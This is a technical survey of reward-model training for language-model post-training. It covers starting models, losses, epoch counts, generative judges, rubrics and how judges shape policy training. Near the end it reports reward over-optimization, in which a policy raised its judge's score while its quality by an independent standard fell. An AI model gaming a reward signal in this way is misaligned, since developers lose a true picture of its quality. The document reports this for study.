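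A newer starting model doesn't always produce a better reward model. When Qwen3 came out during NVIDIA's project, the team tried it in place of Qwen2.5. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that the 14-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen2.5 scored 93.22 on RewardBench, while the one built on Qwen3 scored 91.72 with reasoning mode off and 46.38 with it on. The team suspects that Qwen3's training focused on maths and code at the expense of general preferences.

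The 46.38 is probably weak evidence about the starting model. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, so a model that had learned nothing would score around 50. This one scored 29 on the chat questions, which looks more like a formatting fault than a weak starting point. The smaller deficit is more believable because it appears elsewhere. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the baseline from Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer in 92.6% of held-out pairs and the one from Qwen3 8B in 90.3%. Skywork's second-generation reward models scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 when built on Llama 3.1 8B and 78.4 when built on Qwen3 8B. None of these results shows why Qwen3 does worse, and Llama may simply be unusually good for this purpose.

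Another option is to start from a model already trained on preferences, such as WorldPM, which is Qwen2.5-72B further trained on about 15 million preference pairs. NVIDIA's team found that reward models built on WorldPM were ahead early in training, but that those built on ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.15 against 94.08. The extra stage seems to have added little when the team had 82,000 good pairs to train on, but it might still help a developer who has only a few thousand.

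### Size and data

Ouyang and colleagues chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, while recent recipes often use 70 billion or more. In the RewardBench 2 sweep, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters on the combined data raised scores by 4.0 points for Tülu SFT and 3.3 for Llama Instruct. The 70-billion-parameter models had fewer tuning runs, so their real advantage may be larger. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that small reward models were influenced more by an answer's style, and larger ones by its overall quality.

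The Meta baselines also improve with size, but less smoothly. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 83.9% at 0.6 billion parameters, 86.5% at 1.7 billion, 90.3% at both 4 and 8 billion, 93.2% at 14 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. Between 8 and 14 billion, the batch size drops from 32 to 16, which doubles the number of updates, so some of the apparent benefit of size could come from the extra updates. This doesn't affect the comparison the experiment was designed to make, which is between losses at each size, because settings are identical within a size.

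Better data can improve a reward model more than a larger starting model does. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tülu pairs raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu SFT reward model by 4.7 points, while moving to 70 billion parameters with the Tülu pairs alone raised it by 2.7. The combination beat either set alone for all five of the starting models with full results. Malik and colleagues also found that using only part of either set gave worse results, but they give no figures.

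Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct gained the most from combining the Tülu and Skywork pairs, but roughly half of its improvement comes from one small domain of RewardBench 2, Ties. Each Ties question has several equally good answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one. The domain has only 102 questions but makes up a sixth of the average. Qwen scored 62.4 on it with the Tülu pairs alone, 56.0 with the Skywork pairs alone, and 87.6 with both.

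Skywork's apparent win over Tülu has a similar problem. The Skywork set has less than a third as many pairs, yet it produced a higher average for all five starting models. Most of that lead comes from the Focus domain, where Skywork scored 93.7 and Tülu 71.3 when training started from the Tülu SFT model. The wrong answers in Focus are responses to slightly rewritten versions of the prompts. Skywork's training data probably contains similar examples, because one of its sources is OffsetBias, which inspired NVIDIA's off-topic pairs. Without Focus, Tülu has the higher average for three of the five starting models. It also scores 8 to 13 points higher on factuality for all five.

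### Losses for rankings and strong preferences

The Bradley-Terry loss takes one pair at a time and ignores how much better the chosen answer was. InstructGPT's pairs came from rankings, and to avoid overfitting, Ouyang and colleagues kept each ranking's pairs in one batch and averaged their losses. For $K$ ranked answers, the loss on one prompt is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

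where $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. Suppose a contractor ranks three answers and the reward model scores them 2.0, 0.8 and 0.1, in the right order. The gaps are 1.2, 0.7 and 1.9, the losses are 0.263, 0.403 and 0.139, and the average is 0.269. The middle answer lost to the first, which pulls its score down with a strength of 0.23, and beat the third, which pulls it up with a strength of 0.33. In a single update these largely cancel. If the pairs are shuffled across the dataset, the model instead gets two separate chances to memorise the same text, pulling in opposite directions.

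When a prompt has nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over shuffled pairs is closer to eight passes over the answers. This makes InstructGPT's early overfitting much less surprising. Lambert adds that averaging over each prompt's pairs stops long rankings from dominating. Without averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four, since it has 36 pairs instead of 6. Grouping the pairs also saves computation, because the model scores each of the nine answers once instead of scoring two answers for each of the 36 pairs.

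The Plackett-Luce model, which according to Lambert the Starling models used, uses a ranking more directly. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. For the scores above, the probability of the first choice is $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{0.8}+e^{0.1}) \approx 0.69$ and that of the second is $e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8}+e^{0.1}) \approx 0.67$. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.46 and a loss of 0.775. This counts a ranking as one observation instead of treating its pairs as independent. With two answers, Plackett-Luce is identical to Bradley-Terry, so the choice between them doesn't matter for the many datasets that contain only pairs.

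Llama 2's annotators also said how strongly they preferred an answer, and Meta used this by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the sigmoid:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

For the earlier pair with scores 2.0 and 0.8, a margin of 1 reduces the gap used in the loss from 1.2 to 0.2, which raises the loss from 0.263 to 0.598. The size of the gradient on each score nearly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.45. Training therefore keeps widening the gap on strongly preferred pairs after the plain loss would have mostly stopped doing so.

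With a margin, the sigmoid of the gap is no longer the predicted chance that a judge prefers the answer. If judges would prefer one answer 80% of the time, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, but with a margin of 1 it is lowest at 2.39. That's fine if the aim is a strong training signal, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. One plausible reason is that, with enough data, a model trained with the plain loss learns much of the same thing. Annotators presumably agree more often about answers that differ a lot, and consistent labels already widen the gap between the answers' scores. With less data, a margin based on annotators' ratings shows which gaps should be wide before the model has seen enough agreement to learn this from the labels. The margin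 may therefore still be worth trying on a small, carefully rated dataset.

### Training on ratings instead of pairs

If annotators rate each answer separately, a reward model can learn to predict the ratings by regression. The usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, so predicting 2.5 for an answer rated 4 gives a loss of 2.25. NVIDIA trained the reward model in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) this way, with a separate output for each rated attribute. HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset of such ratings, covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

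Regression scores have a natural zero, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, because they are tied to a rating scale. The rating guidelines define what a 4 for a poem or a 2 for some code means. A developer can also choose how much each attribute counts, and might give verbosity a negative weight. But people use rating scales differently. Wang and colleagues point out that two annotators may disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 even when they would agree about which of two answers is better.

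Regression and Bradley-Terry losses need different labels, so a difference in results may come from the data rather than the loss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), many of the same NVIDIA researchers added preference labels to answers that already had ratings, which allowed a matched comparison. They ended up training first by regression and then with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. This combination suggests that ratings and preferences contain somewhat different information, and it gives little reason to consider either loss clearly better.

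A table in *RLBFF* allows another fairly close comparison. Alongside the Bradley-Terry baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a model to output "yes" or "no" for whether a single answer was helpful, using labels on which all three annotators agreed. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Both models used the same source of prompts and answers and trained for at most one epoch. The yes-or-no model scored 79.9 on RM-Bench and 71.4 on JudgeBench, against 78.5 and 68.9 for Bradley-Terry. Both tests mostly measure correctness. JudgeBench has only a few hundred items, so the 2.5-point gap is about ten items. The two losses look about equally good here, and the use of unanimous labels could account for any real difference.

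All these losses use only the score at the end of the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss to train the scores at earlier tokens too. One penalises the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final one, and the other penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. In both penalties, the code treats the later score as fixed, so training moves the earlier score towards it. Each intermediate score should then approximate the expected final score, given the answer so far.

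The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging pairs from only the first half of each answer rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on full answers barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.6%. Large penalty weights damage the final score. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising the weight of the first penalty from 0.01 to 1.0 cut full-answer accuracy from 92.7% to 72.8%. The method most clearly helps developers who want to see where an answer goes wrong, although the paper also reports better RewardBench 2 scores for the larger models, especially on safety and focus.

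### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

In his lecture, Lambert repeats the usual advice to train for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. Many projects follow it, but far fewer have published a test of it. Wang and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch" and cite *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) and the 2024 paper that introduced HelpSteer2. Malik and colleagues cite the HelpSteer2 paper both as an example of training for one epoch and as an example of good results from two or more. Both descriptions could be right if the paper covers models trained for different lengths, but it isn't very strong evidence for a general rule.

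The *Nemotron-Cascade* team did at least test the one-epoch rule, but they didn't report the scores, so readers can't tell whether a second epoch ruined the model or lowered its score by a tenth of a point. According to Malik and colleagues, recent reward models trained for several epochs also came without ablations to explain that choice.

The rule makes sense in theory, because most pairs have only one label, and that label may be wrong. Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. The correct reward gap is then $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. But the dataset contains only one person's choice, and the loss on that choice keeps falling as the gap grows, however large the gap gets. If that person preferred B, the loss falls as the gap grows in the wrong direction.

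Wrong labels do little harm in the first epoch. Each pair is new to the model, so it can predict the label only from general patterns it learned on earlier pairs, and random errors partly cancel. From the second epoch on, the model can also lower the loss by memorizing individual labels, including the wrong ones.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao attribute the problem to comparisons that appear too rarely in the data. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way from full certainty that A is better towards the model's own predicted probability. If a label has softened to 0.8, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.39 instead of at infinity, so further training doesn't keep widening the gap. Labels that conflict with everything else the model has learned soften fastest, which means the method can also weaken labels that were unusual but correct.

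### What happened when Malik and colleagues tried longer training

The RewardBench 2 sweep provides actual numbers. In its first stage, Malik and colleagues trained for one, two and three epochs in five configurations:

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu pairs | 1e-6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu pairs | 3e-6 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
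| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu pairs | 2e-5 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork pairs | 3e-6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tülu pairs | 3e-6 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped in four of the five, but two of the gains, 1.1 and 0.3, are no larger than the variation between repeat runs. The other two, 2.9 and 3.5, are harder to attribute to that variation. Elsewhere, the paper lists a reward model built on the final Tülu model with both datasets, which went from 64.8 to 68.7 with a second epoch at the lowest learning rate. A third epoch never improved on the second, so the researchers dropped it from the later runs.

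At the highest learning rate the pattern reverses, and every extra epoch cost about 3 points. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of how much training each model received. For the nine runs on Tülu pairs from the Tülu SFT model, in units of one epoch at 1e-6, the scores line up like this:

| Amount of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
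| Score | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 and 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The two runs with an amount of 3 scored the same, though one used three epochs at the lowest learning rate and the other used one epoch at the middle rate. Across the other runs, scores rise with the amount to a peak at 6 and then fall. The measure is crude and there are only nine runs, but the pattern suggests that a second epoch helped mainly where the first had left the model undertrained. A somewhat higher learning rate might have achieved the same result in one epoch, but the sweep didn't test any rates between 3e-6 and 2e-5, so it can't confirm this.

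The amount of training can't be the whole explanation. The Skywork set has less than a third as many pairs as the Tülu set, so one epoch involves far fewer updates if the batch size is the same. If undertraining were the only factor, a second epoch at the same learning rate should have helped more on Skywork than on Tülu, but it helped less. The curated Skywork pairs may be easier to learn, or noisier labels may make the model memorise sooner. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

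Malik and colleagues also selected the best of their 120 models for each of eighteen combinations of starting model and data, and eight of those eighteen had trained for two epochs. This is good evidence against a strict one-epoch rule, but it doesn't support a two-epoch rule either. They add that longer training didn't inherently make a reward model less useful in reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA's finding can also be true. Its reward model had 72 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the models in the epoch tests, and large models tend to memorise training data faster. More than half of its pairs had human labels, which may be less consistent than GPT-4o's labels in the Tülu set. Either difference could make another epoch harmful sooner. The early best checkpoint in *RLBFF* is consistent with this, since that model had around 70 billion parameters and learned from human labels.

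The choice of measure can also make the same model look overfitted or improved. Suppose a reward model scores the worse response in a pair 1 point above the better one after one epoch, and 5 points above it after a second. The loss on that pair rises from 1.31 to 5.01, but the accuracy doesn't change, because the ranking was already wrong. A developer who watches the loss on held-out pairs may therefore stop after one epoch, while one who watches accuracy may continue. This may have helped the one-epoch rule spread, but it can't explain the difference between NVIDIA's result and RewardBench 2's, because both teams used accuracy benchmarks.

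It makes sense to try two epochs when training a small reward model with a low learning rate, and to save checkpoints during the first epoch when training a large one on human labels. Both take little compute by the standards of post-training. In *RLBFF*, training the Bradley-Terry baseline took 30 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while training the policy with the paper's own method took 864 hours on the same kind of machine. The compute needed for a second epoch is therefore a poor reason not to publish a comparison of one and two epochs.

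## When do recipes use a written judgment or a rubric in place of a scalar score?

A scalar reward model returns a score without a reason, and a developer who wants it to reward something else has to collect new preference pairs and retrain it. A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, and the developer can often change what it rewards by editing its instructions. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's 2026 report on a large reasoning model, gives as a reason for using such judges alongside a trained reward model that they let the developer adjust the policy's behaviour quickly, without waiting for new labels.

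Judges that write out their reasoning are slow, though. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues report that scalar models took under 0.1 seconds per task, while reasoning judges took over 10 seconds. Their reasoning judge also took about 17 times as long to train as the Bradley-Terry baseline on the same kind of machine. Developers therefore have good reason to save written judgments for answers that no program can check.

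### Training a judge to give verdicts

The simplest way to train a generative reward model is supervised. The developer puts a prompt and two answers into the model's context, asks which answer is better, and trains the model to output the letter of the answer that annotators preferred. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, a paper on using such judges in reinforcement learning, write the loss on one pair as

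$$L(\phi) = -\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid c, x, y_a, y_b)$$

where $c$ is the instruction to the judge, $x$ is the prompt, $l$ is the correct letter and $w$ is the letter the judge outputs. This is ordinary next-token training on a single token.

The loss is similar to Bradley-Terry because a language model turns its raw token scores $z$ into probabilities with the same exponential formula that Bradley-Terry uses for answers. If A and B are the only likely outputs, $P(A) = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$. But a scalar model scores each answer separately, so its scores always put the answers in a consistent order. A pairwise judge reads both answers at once, so it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Its verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. When Wang and colleagues tested the public judge RewardAnything-8B on JudgeBench, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first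 and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders for 62.6% of pairs.

To teach a judge to reason, supervised training needs examples of reasoning, which *RRC* takes from the annotators' written feedback in HelpSteer3. Reinforcement learning does not need these examples, because the judge writes several pieces of reasoning of its own about the same pair, each ending in a verdict. A program compares the verdicts with the label, and training makes the outputs with correct verdicts more likely.

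A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares outputs for the same prompt. Suppose the judge produces eight outputs for a pair and six have the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct output gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every output gets 0 and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a bad argument that reaches the right verdict counts as much as a good one.

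Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used GRPO to train judges of short stories. Their early comparison suggests that it works much better than imitating a larger model's reasoning. Their starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, agreed with the reference labels on 60.0% of pairs. Fine-tuning with STaR, which reuses the model's own successful reasoning, raised agreement to 60.7%. Imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model gave 64.7%, and GRPO gave 83.2%.

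The same paper includes a reward bonus that seems meant to discourage position bias but has practically no effect. The researchers doubled the reward for correct verdicts whenever most of the judge's verdicts were right in both answer orders. Doubling every correct reward in a group also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so GRPO's normalization cancels the bonus. In the example above, the outputs would still get +0.58 and −1.73. A recipe report that only listed the bonus would have led readers to copy it.

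### Turning a verdict into a reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for each answer, and the obvious source is the probability of the judge's verdict. In the baseline that *RRC* describes, the judge compares each sampled answer with one reference answer from the same policy, and the reward is the probability of the letter that stands for the sampled answer. This works poorly when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Once it has written that answer A is clearer and more accurate, the letter A is almost certain to follow, so a slightly better answer and a far better one both get a reward close to 1.

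The paper instead rewards each answer in proportion to the number of comparisons it wins. If the policy samples four answers and the judge compares every pair, an answer that beats the other three gets a reward of 3 (times a constant), and one that loses every comparison gets 0. Repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote reduces noise. If the resulting verdicts form a cycle, those with the most votes take priority.

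A variant compares each sampled answer with a set of "anchor" answers from a fixed reference model. This is meant to save computation, but comparing 16 answers with eight anchors each takes 128 judgments, while comparing every pair of the 16 takes 120. Another advantage of anchors is that the standard of comparison stays fixed as the policy changes.

Microsoft AI trained its reward model to score several answers at once. The model reads a prompt and a group of answers, and learns by supervised fine-tuning to output the scores from 1 to 5 that humans gave the answers, in order. Seeing the whole group lets it compare the answers, but the later scores are noisier because each one also depends on the scores already written. Microsoft AI therefore runs the trained model once per answer, rotating the group so that a different answer comes first each time, and reads only the first score. The reward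 is the probability that the model assigns to a score of 5.

This formula favours answers with a higher chance of being excellent, even if their expected score is lower. Suppose the model gives one answer a 30% chance of a 5, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 3, for an expected score of 4.2. Another answer has a 40% chance of a 5, 10% of a 4 and 50% of a 3. Its expected score is 3.9, but it gets a reward of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. Microsoft AI reports that this signal was more stable than the alternatives it considered, but gives no figures. The choice fits the argument in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model most needs to be accurate on excellent answers.

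### Yes-or-no principles

In reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), the judge gets one answer and one principle, such as "clarity of expression", and outputs yes or no. It is trained on about 33,000 examples covering 1,414 distinct principles, drawn from the short judgments that Wang and colleagues extracted from annotators' comments. As in their yes-or-no model of helpfulness, the reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a natural zero, at a "yes" probability of 0.5. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. The judge scores each principle separately, so the same answer can score well on clarity and badly on accuracy, and a developer can choose which principles to reward after the judge is trained.

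Wang and colleagues trained one judge that outputs its verdict immediately and another that reasons first. They call the first a scalar reward model because it generates only one token, although it keeps the language model's usual output layer. PrincipleBench, in the table below, is their own test and has 487 items on qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition.

| Reward model | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
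|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (implied) | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Immediate yes or no | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| The same judge, one principle for every test item | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 81.9 | 70.9 | |
| Yes or no after reasoning | Qwen3-32B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The fair comparison is between the Bradley-Terry model and the immediate judge, since both learned from feedback on the same prompts and answers. The immediate judge leads by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. Most of its gain on RM-Bench comes from the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It scored 80.5 on those pairs, against 64.2 for the Bradley-Terry model, but was slightly behind on easy pairs. Asking about one particular quality seems to make a judge less distracted by presentation.

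Wang and colleagues also gave the immediate judge a principle chosen for each type of test question, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they chose "ethical compliance", which fits so poorly that benchmark scores may have influenced the choice. When the judge used "accuracy of information" for every question, its lead over Bradley-Terry shrank to 2 points on JudgeBench, though it kept two thirds of its lead on RM-Bench. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, the lead was only about 1 point on each test, even with the chosen principles. The method probably helps, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

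An ablation supports the strict filter that Wang and colleagues used to match annotators' judgments. The judge scored 76.3 on JudgeBench with their similarity threshold of 0.8, 72.3 with a looser threshold that nearly tripled the data, and 73.7 with a tighter one that cut the data by two thirds.

The reasoning judge did best on the two tests of correctness but worse than Bradley-Terry on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models, because they are trained mainly on mathematics and code, focus on whether an answer is correct and neglect whether it is clear or repetitive. The starting model could also explain the result, since this judge was trained from Qwen3, which has been a weaker starting point than Llama for scalar reward models too. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

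The paper's policy training has the same problem on a larger scale. Qwen3-32B improved from 44.0 to 55.6 on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, when trained with the reasoning judge, but only to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model. The two reward models differ in starting model, training method, use of reasoning and access to principles. Training Qwen3-32B against the immediate judge would have narrowed down the cause of the gap a lot, but Wang and colleagues used that judge only on a different policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which went from 5.7 to 11.9.

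### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric extends the same idea from one principle to a list written for the particular prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs no human preference labels. Before reinforcement learning starts, GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for each prompt. A smaller model looks for constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, and writes the code to check them. The criteria then stay fixed, so every answer to a prompt is judged by the same standard.

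During training, a judge model marks each criterion separately as met, partly met or not met, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The rubric score is the weighted average of these values $v_i$:

$$s_r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for an apology to a customer, and the criteria are accepting responsibility (weight 3), offering a remedy (weight 2) and keeping a warm tone (weight 1). A reply that accepts responsibility, only hints at a remedy and sounds cold scores $(3 + 1 + 0)/6 \approx 0.67$. The judge also marks the whole reply out of ten, and a mark of, say, 7 becomes 0.7. If the reply passes one of two coded checks, its score on the checks is 0.5. With equal weights, the reward is the average of the three scores, about 0.62. In the actual training runs, the weight of the overall mark fell over time.

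Weng and colleagues tested the parts of this reward with a kind of ablation that recipe reports rarely include. They trained the same policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the same prompts and settings, and changed only the reward. The RewardBench 2 column in the table gives the reward's accuracy, and the other columns give the trained policy's scores on instruction following (IFEval) and writing (WritingBench).

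| Reward | RewardBench 2 | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (policy before training) | | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall mark only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and coded checks | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The best evidence for rubrics is the comparison between the rubric and the overall mark, because the same judge model produced both. The rubric was 3 points worse at ranking fixed answers, but the policy trained with it scored 57.9 on writing, against 53.2 for the policy trained with the overall mark, and the two followed instructions equally well. One possible reason is that many decent answers get similar overall marks but different rubric scores.

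Rubrics beat Skywork's scalar model on average, but nearly all of their lead comes from instruction following. Across three benchmarks (the two in the table and IFBench), the policy trained with the scalar model averaged 44.2, compared with 47.2 for the rubric alone and 49.9 for the full combination. IFEval uses code to check explicit constraints, much as the coded part of the reward does, so the training was unusually close to the test. On writing, the small scalar model beat the rubric alone and scored within a point of the full combination.

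The judge was also a newer and larger model than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and GPT-5 wrote the criteria. The reported spread over three runs is around half a point on WritingBench, but the untrained policy has a similar spread, so it probably comes from repeating the test rather than the training. The full combination's advantage on writing could easily be due to chance.

A practical worry is that the method depends on a strong rubric writer. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the openly available Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the RewardBench 2 score fell from 77.0 to 75.0 for the rubric alone and from 85.1 to 84.5 for the combination. They didn't repeat the policy training with the new rubrics.

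### How recipes combine these rewards

In *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI combines a reward model trained only on human preferences with coded checks and judges that usually follow a rubric for general helpfulness and safety. For instruction following, a judge answers yes or no to each criterion several times, and Microsoft AI averages the results.

Such rewards use different scales, so when they are added together, the one with the largest numbers dominates. Microsoft AI also wanted some requirements to be non-negotiable. In one audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke its safety rules still received a score of at least 3 from the reward model. An answer that the safety judge rejects therefore gets the minimum reward, however well written it is.

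For instruction following, if the policy's sampled answers differ in how well they follow the instructions, the reward depends only on that difference. If they all tie, the reward depends on the reward model's assessment of their general quality. This quality reward should matter more as training goes on, because a policy that usually follows instructions produces more ties. However, averaging several noisy judgments makes exact ties less common, so how often the quality reward applies depends heavily on how the code defines a tie.

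Microsoft AI also found that rubrics tend to make answers longer and more heavily formatted. It counters this with the reward model and a penalty for answers whose length falls outside a normal range for the prompt. The report does not ablate any of these choices, although several solve problems that anyone combining rewards would face.

Outlines of other recent recipes suggest that learned judges supply a smaller share of the training signal than they used to. Interconnects' 2026 podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* lists the stages of the main open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 merged six specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V4 merged more than ten. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also used more than ten specialists, in areas such as reasoning, code, mathematics and agentic tasks. GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning,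 then agentic tasks, then general use. Olmo 3 kept the older sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Tests and known answers can supply much of the reward for mathematics and code, which leaves judges and rubrics mainly for general use. In Lambert's view, reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers adds that most leading recipes have dropped DPO and put human preferences into the reward instead. Weng and colleagues cite the DeepSeek-V4 report and one from Xiaomi among recent signs that rubrics, generative judges and programmed checks matter in large-scale training. An outline of the training stages shows where a judge might be useful, but not how the developers trained the judge or whether it beat a scalar model.

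### Does a judge that reasons train a better policy?

Two studies from 2026 compare judges inside the training loop. *RRC* trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same HelpSteer3 preferences from the same starting model, and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs of answers, but most of this advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. The table shows the policies' scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a language model, when the policies themselves reason before answering.

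| Reward | 3-billion-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Probability of the verdict, after reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Probability of the verdict, no reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Wins against anchors, after reasoning | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The fine-tuned policy scored 27.4 before reinforcement learning. Whether the judge reasoned changed the score by about a point, in opposite directions for the two sizes. Counting wins instead of using the probability added around 4 points, so how the researchers turned the verdict into a reward mattered more than reasoning did. Some of that gain may come from extra judging, because the probability method compares each answer with a single reference, while counting wins uses several. The generative model was also trained on annotators' written explanations, and the scalar model was not.

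Raychev and colleagues studied reasoning more directly. They used pairs of short stories from Reddit and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs to give a verdict without reasoning. This model, which they call Gold, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and they used it in place of human readers from then on. Gold labelled about 22,000 pairs for training smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained an answer-only judge by supervised fine-tuning and a thinking judge by GRPO.

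The researchers then used the judges to train policies through online DPO. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the DPO loss makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The researchers discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts. This method needs no numerical reward, so the collapse of verdict probabilities can't explain the results. Gold compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

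Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than answer-only judges at every size. As trainers they usually did worse:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
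| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven out of eight. The intervals exclude zero in five settings, but they cover only the uncertainty from Gold's comparisons. Each setting has only one training run. The four settings with 4-billion-parameter judges probably shared the same two trained judges, so one thinking judge that happened to train poorly could have affected all four results.

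Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more points after their peak, 130 on average compared with 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, Gold's rating of the policy dropped from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the judge's rating kept rising. This is reward over-optimization, in which the policy raises its judge's score without improving by the standard the judge is supposed to represent.

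A separate experiment used checkpoints from the training of one thinking judge. The judge's agreement with Gold rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained a better policy than the 300-step one. This is a good reason to try earlier checkpoints as well as the final one, but a single comparison between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence that the extra accuracy did harm.

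Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters, but the 8-billion-parameter thinking judge slightly beat the 14-billion one. Across all settings, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points in the average of the five best snapshots, and doubling the size of a thinking judge with a gain of about 116. These slopes come from only 16 runs, so they may not predict the results of other experiments well.

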